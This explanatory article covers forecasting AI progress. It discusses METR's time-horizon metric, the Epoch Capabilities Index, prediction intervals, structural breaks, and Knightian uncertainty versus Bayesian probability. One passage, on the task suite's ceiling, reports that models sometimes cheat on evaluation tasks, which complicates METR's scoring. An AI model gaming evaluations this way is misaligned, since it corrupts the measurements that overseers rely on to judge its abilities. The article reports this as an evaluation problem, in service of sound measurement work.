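# Trend variation and structural breaks in forecasts of AI progress

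## How AI progress is measured and extrapolated

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as completing a month of a programmer's work without help. Forecasters commonly use a measure of capability that researchers have recorded for many models over several years. They fit a line or curve, called the trend, to these measurements and extend it until it reaches the chosen level.

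A forecast that extrapolates a trend can be wrong for two reasons. The trend may still hold while new results scatter around it. This is called variation, and past data give some idea of its size. Or the process that generates the results may change permanently, so that the old trend no longer describes it. Statisticians call this a structural break, or break. Either can produce a single surprising result, and the right forecast depends on which one did.

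Much of the current discussion relies on two measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the time horizon, and the research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each measure combines a model's results on many tests into one number.

### The time horizon

The time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system runs. AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

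Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script among four file names, takes 3 seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates.

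AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, inside software that lets them run commands and use tools. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline, separately for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h - \log t]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

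Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8. In the 2025 data, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At a ratio of five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Because the curve is symmetric in the logarithm of task length, the same model would have a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task.

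These percentages average over very uneven results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. When Kwa and colleagues timed real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

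A larger dispute concerns what the tasks represent. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research work, and that the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues also found lower success on messier tasks, but success improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. If that similarity has held, AI systems would reach a given task length later in real work than on the benchmark, but the two trends would have similar slopes. Naam interprets the newer data as showing that the slopes differ too.

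### The logarithmic scale and the doubling time

Horizons in the 2025 paper range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), a 3,300-fold increase. On a linear chart 30 centimetres high with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would be a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, and most of the history would be too close to the bottom to read.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, then appears as a straight line. The doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double, and it follows directly from the slope. If the line is

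$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{date},$$

then *b* is the number of doublings per day and 1/*b* is the doubling time in days. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes amounts to nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

The finding that the points fall near a straight line on this axis is empirical. METR compared the exponential with a linear curve and with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better. It also considered a logistic curve for the trend itself, which would eventually flatten. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. Past data that show no slowdown are therefore only weak evidence about whether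 one will come later.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score models. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale that can remain useful after any one of them saturates.

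The index can combine benchmarks of different difficulty because some models have been tested on more than one. Epoch's data include three mathematics tests of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be compared through GPT-4o mini, whose two scores indicate how much harder the competition problems are. One edition of the index used 1,123 such results, from 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

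Epoch AI fits all of them at once with the formula

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

where *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Nobody observes *C* directly. It is a latent quantity, and the fit chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the observed scores.

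The formula has the same shape as METR's, with capability in place of log *h* and difficulty in place of log *t*. METR takes its difficulty ratings from human working times, while Epoch infers them from the models' own results, so an ECI score has no natural unit. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 is not "15% better" than one of 130. Because the score takes the place of a logarithm in the formula, the ECI needs no logarithmic axis, and steady progress appears as a constant number of points per year.

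Epoch AI refits the whole index as new models and benchmarks arrive, which changes old scores. The original GPT-4 scored 126 in the data Epoch used on 1 September 2026. By November its score was 122, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's published scores.

### From a fitted line to a date

A fitted trend line can be extended to calculate when AI will reach a given milestone. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work. That is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, those doublings take about 1,350 days and end around the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is somewhat later, mid-2029, because it extrapolates from the fitted line, and o3 lay above that line. With the 143-day doubling time that the paper reports for 2024 models, the same calculation from o3 gives late 2027.

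The paper also gives an 80% interval for the date, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The interval reflects the limited number of tasks, runs and models, noise in the human times, and some choices of method. It leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty.

A small invented example shows where an interval of this general kind comes from. Five models appear six months apart, with scores on an index like the ECI:

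| Model | Month of release | Score | Value on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 99 | 100 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 108 | 106 | +2 |
| C | 12 | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| D | 18 | 116 | 118 | −2 |
| E | 24 | 125 | 124 | +1 |

The line minimizes the sum of squared residuals. A residual is a model's actual score minus the value on the line. The line starts at 100 and has a slope, or rate of progress, of one point a month. The squared residuals add up to 10. Dividing by 3 (five models minus the two estimated numbers, the starting level and the slope) and taking the square root gives a typical scatter of 1.83 points.

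At month 30 the line reaches 130. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, if the model is right. For a sixth model in month 30, the 90% interval is

$$130 \pm 2.35 \times 1.83 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{(30-12)^2}{360}} \approx 130 \pm 6.2$$

or roughly 124 to 136. The multiplier 2.35 comes from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for how little five points reveal about the scatter. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter, and the other terms for uncertainty about the line's height and slope. The last term grows with distance from the middle of the data (month 12), so the interval widens the further ahead one looks.

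Epoch AI builds the band around its ECI trend on the same principle. It also refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, because the scores are themselves estimates.

All of this assumes the model is right. The interval covers scatter around a trend that continues, but not the possibility that the trend's slope will change.

### One new point above the line

Suppose the sixth model scores 136, six points above the line and just inside the interval. Suppose also that the milestone is a score of 160.

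The new model may simply be a good one, in which case the old trend line still holds and scores reach 160 in month 60. Or its developer may have found an improvement that every later model keeps but that does not change the pace of progress afterwards. The line then moves up by six points and keeps its old slope, which statisticians call a level shift. Progress may also have sped up after model E, which they call a slope change. Measured from the line's value of 124 in month 24, the new model's score of 136 in month 30 is a gain of twelve points in six months, twice the old rate.

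| Reading of the new score | Expected score in month 36 | Month in which the trend reaches 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 136 | 60 |
| One-off jump | 142 | 54 |
| Steeper trend | 148 | 42 |

The same six scores are consistent with all of these dates, which lie up to a year and a half apart. A score from one more model may not show whether the trend has changed. In month 36 the interval around the old line runs from about 129 to 143, so a score of 142 would be within normal scatter and also exactly as expected after a one-off jump. Refitting a single line through all six points does not distinguish the explanations either. That line rises about 13.7 points a year and reaches 160 between months 53 and 54, close to the date for a one-off jump, although it contains no jump.

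The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is now above the earlier trend but within its 90% interval. Globaia puts the frontier at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of November 2026. The line that Epoch AI fitted to earlier models rises 14 points a year and gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different editions of the index.

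METR considered time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in spring 2026. It published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report in The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, a little over half the 207 days in the 2025 paper.

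## Risk with a known spread and uncertainty without one

A prediction interval around a fitted trend does not measure the probability that the trend will change. A forecaster who wants to allow for a change has to estimate that probability separately, and economists and statisticians have disagreed for a century about whether such an estimate is meaningful.

### Knight and Keynes on incalculable odds

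In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight argued that businesses in a competitive market make profits from decisions whose odds nobody can work out. Taking calculable risks cannot explain profit, he argued, because firms can turn calculable losses into ordinary costs. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and adds the loss to the price. An insurer that covers thousands of buildings can do the same with fire losses, though a single homeowner cannot.

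Knight describes three ways of arriving at a probability:

- Calculation, which he calls a priori probability. Nobody needs to throw a perfect die to learn that the chance of a six is one in six.
- Counting, or statistical probability. No principle yields the share of a city's buildings that will burn next year, so insurers tabulate fires.
- Estimates. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory forms an opinion about how the investment will turn out, and often also about how likely that opinion is to be right. Too few similar cases exist to count.

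Knight uses "risk" for probabilities that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for the manufacturer's situation, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty. He writes that the two differ in whether anyone knows how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances. With uncertainty, people usually can't form such a group because the case is too unusual.

Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. Buildings differ, so even fire statistics come from imperfect groups, and using last year's proportion for next year depends on the causes of fire acting as they did before. Hardly any decision, meanwhile, lacks all basis for comparison. Other manufacturers have enlarged factories, and one can always find a class of similar cases if the standard of similarity is loose enough, but the success rate in that class may not be useful for judging this manufacturer's chances. Knight also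 pointed out that one can group a person's past judgments instead of the events, and measure how often that person has been right. Forecasters' track records work this way, and they help most when the earlier questions resemble the new one. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead may be only weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare breaks.

Sixteen years later, John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment*. He considered roulette not uncertain at all, life expectancy slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. For the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability. He wrote that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They treat the present as a better guide to the future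 than past experience justifies, and they ignore changes whose nature nobody can foresee. Extending a trend line without considering breaks is a clear example. They also fall back on the average opinion, which can shift suddenly because so little supports it.

### The argument from betting

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proposed a way to put a number on such beliefs. His 1926 essay *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931) measured a person's degree of belief by the odds they would accept on a bet. Someone who will stake $1 on an event to win $2, but no less, treats the event as having a probability of one third.

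The prices a forecaster would pay for bets have to obey the laws of probability, or the forecaster can face a certain loss. Suppose a forecaster pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a new method replaces large language models by 2030, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if none does. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster spends $1.20 to receive $1 and loses 20 cents either way. A forecaster who avoids such losses will set two prices that add up to $1, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

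The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the same approach, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended it from bets to choices in general. Savage listed postulates that he thought a rational person's choices should satisfy. A person should be able to rank all available options consistently. If two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them (Savage's "sure-thing principle"). The size of a prize should not change which event the person would rather bet on. If a person's choices satisfy these and a few further postulates, an observer can work out the person's probabilities from those choices.

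On this view, anyone who must act and acts consistently already has a probability for the next paradigm shift (a change in the main method of building AI systems). Knight's uncertainty is therefore not a separate category from risk.

Knight had already conceded part of this, writing that when a single case is at stake, people act the same whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they express their confidence as a fraction and treat it like any other chance. The remaining dispute is whether such a fraction can be used for everything that a die's one-in-six chance can.

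### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a situation in which many reasonable people make choices that are inconsistent with any set of probabilities. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the colour is right and nothing otherwise.

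| Choice offered | Common answer | What it implies, if the player has probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Red or black, both from Urn I | Indifferent | Each colour has probability 1/2 in Urn I |
| Red or black, both from Urn II | Indifferent | Each colour has probability 1/2 in Urn II |
| Red from Urn I or red from Urn II | Urn II | Red has a probability below 1/2 in Urn I |
| Black from Urn I or black from Urn II | Urn II | Black has a probability below 1/2 in Urn I |

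Urn I contains only two colours, so their probabilities must add up to one. Two numbers below one half add up to less than one, so no assignment of probabilities fits both of the last two answers.

Ellsberg informally put these choices to many people and reported that a majority preferred Urn II both times. Some were indifferent throughout, and a small minority preferred Urn I. He considered the majority's behaviour deliberate and orderly. People in this group act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

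A defender of Savage can accept all of this, because the postulates are meant as rules for rational choice, and people who break a rule do not refute it. Ellsberg mentions that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa took this view and concluded that people need more practice in following the axioms. The urns show that betting behaviour does not always reveal a probability, since many people distinguish between a probability of one half that they know and one that they have adopted for lack of anything better, but one half may still be the right probability for Urn I. The urns are also a mild case of what worried Knight and Keynes, because the player knows that there are 100 balls and only two colours, while no one knows the possible outcomes of the next decade of AI research in comparable detail.

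The difference between the urns matters even to someone who follows Savage and gives red a probability of one half in each. Suppose they consider all 101 possible mixtures in Urn I equally likely and draw 100 times from each urn, putting the ball back each time. The expected number of reds is 50 for both urns, but the standard deviation (the typical distance from 50) is 5 for Urn II and about 29 for Urn I. The luck of individual draws from Urn II mostly cancels out, while a wrong estimate of the mixture in Urn I makes the expected result of every draw wrong in the same direction.

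The two urns also call for different responses to evidence. After ten reds in a row, the chance of another red is still one half for Urn II but has risen to about 92% for Urn I. So a Bayesian (someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence arrives) can represent Knight's distinction as a spread over possible mixtures. But the Bayesian has to choose that spread, and the 92% figure depends on a guess that all mixtures were equally likely at the start.

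### Related distinctions

Knight's distinction is easily confused with three others.

One distinction is between chance and ignorance. Knight imagines two men in front of an urn. One knows only that it contains red and black balls, while the other knows that there are three reds to every black. If they bet on red, the first would have to assume a one in two chance of winning and the second three in four, although the draw is the same. Ignorance depends on what a person knows, so it can disappear when they learn more. An outsider may not know whether a company has already trained a much better model, but its staff do. When the same model attempts the same task several times, the variation in its results is closer to chance.

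Error in a model's parameters is different from error in the model itself. In the previous section's invented example, more data points would have narrowed the allowance for error in the line's height and slope. But the formula makes no allowance for the possibility that progress follows a curve instead of a line. More data might reveal that mistake, but the formula would still not account for it.

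The econometricians Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, add a distinction between kinds of unpredictability:

- Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary variation in a known distribution, which the available information does nothing to reduce.
- Instance unpredictability comes from rare extreme draws. The distribution stays the same, but nobody knows when such a draw will come or how large it will be.
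- Extrinsic unpredictability comes from unforeseen shifts in the distribution itself.

The Oxford Martin School illustrates all three with dice. Three sixes in a row come up once in 216 tries on average, which is ordinary luck. Ten in a row come up about once in 60 million tries, so any one player is very unlikely to throw them, but someone probably will if a billion people play every day. In the last case, a cheat has hidden a magnet that makes sixes more likely on the cheat's own throws, so the other player's calculations are wrong even if they were done carefully.

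The results that follow a surprising one help show whether it was an extreme draw or a sign that the distribution has shifted. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a draw ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1%, so the chance of two such independent draws in a row is at most one in 10,000. If the mean has moved, one result after another will look extreme relative to the old distribution. Hendry and Mizon observe that flocks of "black swans", the popular name for rare and extreme events, are improbable under an unchanged distribution.

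These distinctions overlap but are not the same. The magnet is an extrinsic shift for the honest player, but the cheat can allow for it. Hendry and Mizon accept that someone with the right information could foresee some shifts, though they call finding that information a daunting task. A shift also differs from an error in the model, because a forecaster may have had the right model and parameters until the process changed.

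### A test for a known spread

How far past data support the spread around a forecast depends on three conditions, which follow from the arguments above. There must be past outcomes similar enough to treat as repeated draws. The process must be stable enough for past errors to describe future ones. And somebody must have checked the coverage of the intervals, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside ranges stated in advance and should be about 90% for 90% intervals.

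Stability is the hardest condition to establish, because a process can look stable until it changes. Hendry and Mizon fitted a model of the year-on-year change in Japan's exports to monthly data from January 2000 to June 2008. The typical residual was 0.039 on a logarithmic scale, and the model passed the standard statistical checks. Exports then fell by more than 70% in a year and later recovered. Over the next 36 months the model's typical error was 0.124, about three times as large, although it forecast only one month ahead and always had the latest figure. Its forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they rose.

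A cruder rule added 95% of the latest change to the latest figure. It fitted the earlier data much worse, with a typical residual of 0.076, but its error after the break was only 0.098. The rule overshot at turning points but adjusted quickly to the new direction. Small residuals in past data are therefore weak evidence of small future errors when the trend may break.

Checking the coverage of forecast intervals takes many forecasts. If 90% intervals are correct, the first five outcomes will all fall inside them 59% of the time. If the intervals really cover only 70% of outcomes, this will still happen 17% of the time, so five successes are weak evidence that the intervals are correct. Twenty forecasts give a better test, because correct intervals would produce six or more misses only about 1% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, but after a break they tend to come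 in runs. Twenty forecasts from a calm period also do not test how the intervals perform in a break.

Four cases show how unevenly forecasts meet these conditions:

| Forecast | Repeated draws | Stable process | Coverage checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw of a die | Unlimited | Yes, unless someone cheats | Easy to check |
| Next model's score | Many earlier models | Plausible for some months, doubtful over years | Few results so far |
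| Date of the next paradigm shift | A handful, depending on the definition | Doubtful | Too few cases |
| Government-ordered halt to AI development | Loose analogies only | No | No comparable cases |

Forecasting the next model's score comes closest to rolling a die, where the spread of outcomes is known. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers well over a hundred models, which gives plenty of residuals to measure. But many of the models come from the same few companies and use similar methods, so the residuals amount to fewer independent draws than their number suggests. There are also signs of instability, such as the shorter doubling time that METR's 2025 paper reported for 2024 models. Scores on the index can also change after a model is released. GPT-4's score fell by four points between September and November 2026, almost as much as the 4.8 points between the middle and the edge of the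 90% interval around Epoch's trend in mid-November. That interval extends a line fitted to data from September, so few later models have tested it. The spread is reasonably well known for the next few months, provided the trend holds and the index stays comparable.

Estimating the rate of paradigm shifts requires deciding what counts as one. Candidates include the turn to deep learning around 2012, the transformer design of 2017, and the 2024 models that OpenAI and others trained to reason at length before answering. Whether these are three events of one kind is a matter of judgment. Even if they are, and such events arrive at random at a constant rate, three cases are compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.8 to 7.8 in a period of the same length, at 90% confidence. A constant rate is also hard to believe, because the field now has far more researchers and computing power than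 in 2012. Estimated rates of breaks in other technologies can help, but only if AI resembles those technologies. The problem is nearly the same as Keynes's example of the obsolescence of a new invention.

A government-ordered halt is even less like the roll of a die. A forecaster could group it with moratoria on nuclear power, bans on human cloning or wartime controls on industry. Each group would give a different estimate of how likely a halt is, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one. The chance of a halt also changes as the trend continues, because the officials who would order it react to the same models whose progress the forecaster is extrapolating. Much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of information, since an official drafting the order would know far more than any outsider. Some forecasters prefer to describe a halt as a separate scenario without giving it a probability.

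The four cases differ by degree, and a single quantity can move from one end of the range towards the other as the forecast date gets further away. The best score a month from now depends mostly on ordinary scatter around the trend, but the best score in 2032 also depends on whether a paradigm shift or a halt happens before then. Past residuals therefore describe less of the spread for later dates.

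The Bayesians are right that a forecaster can give a number in all four cases, and one who has to act will need to. But a forecaster who treats these numbers as equally well supported will lose track of which ones to revise. A few models well outside a tested interval are a good reason to suspect that the trend has changed. A guessed 5% chance of a halt rests on so little evidence that one serious bill in a legislature could reasonably double it.

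Combining the numbers in a simulation hides this difference. A program can draw thousands of possible futures and report a 90% interval for the date of a milestone. Within each future, the scatter in individual model scores partly cancels out. But a wrong guess about the rate of paradigm shifts affects every simulated future, as the unknown mixture in Urn I affects every draw, so running more simulations does not reduce the resulting error. Rejecting every number because some are guesses is the opposite mistake, since it discards the record of past scores, which is informative about the next few months.

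## What can be modelled as variation around a trend

Past data give a usable estimate of four sources of spread in a forecast about a year ahead. The first is error in measuring each model's ability. The second is scatter around the trend, because models land above or below it and companies release them at irregular intervals. The third is uncertainty in the slope of the fitted line. The fourth is variation between analysts, who get different numbers from the same data because they process them differently.

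Doublings are a convenient common unit for variation around a trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, measuring a model's time horizon at twice its true length makes a forecast based on that model four months too early.

### Measurement error in one model's score

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes how METR uses a bootstrap to estimate the error in a single model's horizon. A bootstrap imitates a repeat of the whole test by resampling the results of the real one. METR's tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task in the same way. It fits the logistic curve to this artificial data set and records the 50% horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the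 horizons form the confidence interval.

The program draws whole families because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so twenty similar tasks provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. Repeated attempts at the same task provide even less. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. More attempts would therefore narrow the intervals very little, so METR needs more tasks.

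When it released a larger task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) published these intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

Each interval extends 0.7 to 1.2 doublings on either side of the estimate, or three to five months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

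The errors behind these intervals are largely shared, because every model attempts the same tasks. If the people who timed the tasks were all slow by the same factor *c*, every horizon would be too long by that factor. On the logarithmic scale this adds the same amount to every point:

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

A systematic error in the human task times can shift the trend line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how far this holds in METR's data. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the times for those tasks are too short relative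 to the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

A forecaster can therefore know the rate of progress better than the current level. That helps in predicting how much longer horizons will be in a year, but helps less in predicting when they will reach a working month.

### The ceiling of the task suite

The intervals widen sharply when a model can do nearly everything in the suite, because only failures on long tasks can set an upper limit on its ability. METR's suite of early 2026 contained no task longer than about 30 hours. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite, and the ratio of the upper end of the interval to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3. Human professionals had completed only five of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR used estimated lengths for the rest.

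That gain disappeared with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

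Near the ceiling, even the easiest tasks affect the estimated horizon. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was better than the real one. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to correct it.

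Cheating creates another problem, because an evaluator can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure or as a success, or discard it. METR checks suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the alarm over the Mythos Preview result, arguing that the suite has plenty of room left if one demands 80% success instead of 50%. That is true, but the 80% horizon depends even more on the shape of the fitted curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Marcus also observed, more usefully here, that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the Epoch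 Capabilities Index, which does not share METR's ceiling. A jump that appears on only one measure is more likely to be an artifact of that measure.

Other suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does without writing out its reasoning first. Astra came close to the ceiling of that suite too, and the estimate of its time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour, or almost three doublings.

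Longer tasks would reduce the ceiling problem, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, by Lee's calculation. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also added open-ended work, including a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. A single time horizon is less informative about a model whose results differ this much between kinds of task.

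### Scatter between models and release dates

Models would scatter around the trend line even if METR could measure them perfectly, because companies sometimes find better training methods or release smaller, cheaper models. Forecasters estimate this scatter from the residuals of past models. Those residuals already include the measurement error that differs from model to model, so adding METR's full interval would count that error twice.

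Epoch AI's trend gives a rough figure for the scatter. Its 90% band for mid-November 2026 extends 4.8 points to either side, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The standard deviation is then a little under 0.6 doublings, or 2.5 months at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. This slightly overstates the scatter because the band also allows for error in the trend line itself, so half a doubling is a reasonable round number.

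Release dates also add scatter, because the charts plot each model at the date it was released rather than the date it was ready. If the doubling time is four months, a model held back for three months falls three quarters of a doubling below the trend line. The gaps between releases add some spread too. If leading models appear every two months and the trend crosses a milestone at a random moment between two releases, the next release comes a month later on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 months. This spread is small compared with the other sources.

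Ordinary scatter can easily look like acceleration, as the case of Opus 4.6 shows. METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A four-month doubling time predicts growth by a factor of 1.4 over two months, which leaves another factor of 1.4 to explain. That remainder is half a doubling, or about one standard deviation of ordinary scatter, and both estimates had wide confidence intervals. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

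### Error in the fitted slope

Scatter in the points makes the slope uncertain. For a straight line fitted to models released at dates *x*, the standard error of the slope is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where *s* is the typical residual. In the invented example of five models released over two years, *s* was 1.83 points and the sum was 360, so the standard error is about 0.1 points a month, or 10% of the slope. The sum grows quickly with the length of the record. At a constant rate of releases, a record twice as long has a standard error only about a third as large. Forecasters can't simply use the longest record, though, because it may include a period in which progress had a different pace, and METR's doubling time does vary with the starting year.

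METR also uses a bootstrap to calculate the error in its doubling time. For models released since 2023, it gives a doubling time of 131 days with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, or a standard deviation of about 10%.

METR's change of task suite suggests that a standard deviation of 10% is too low. The older suite had given a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, after which its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper. The new doubling time was only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas the two suites shared most of their tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a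 slightly different mix of difficulties. A standard deviation of 20% is more cautious, although it is a judgement rather than a calculated value.

Another reason for caution is that the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this difficulty from the systems' own results and found that it rises steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

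There may be other flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR has only begun to measure. If ability keeps improving steadily and the horizon enters a flat stretch, the horizon will appear to accelerate because of the tasks, not because of any change in AI research. Plotting estimated difficulty against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian do, would reveal the flat stretch.

### The analyst's choices

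Two careful analysts can get different horizons from the same results. METR estimated the size of this effect in its March 2026 note by changing one analytical choice at a time and recalculating.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fix a mistake in the fitting procedure | Up to −20% for recent models |
| Use a different curve for success rates | Up to −35% for recent models |
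| Use only unpublished tasks | −40% for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | −10% to −15% for recent models |
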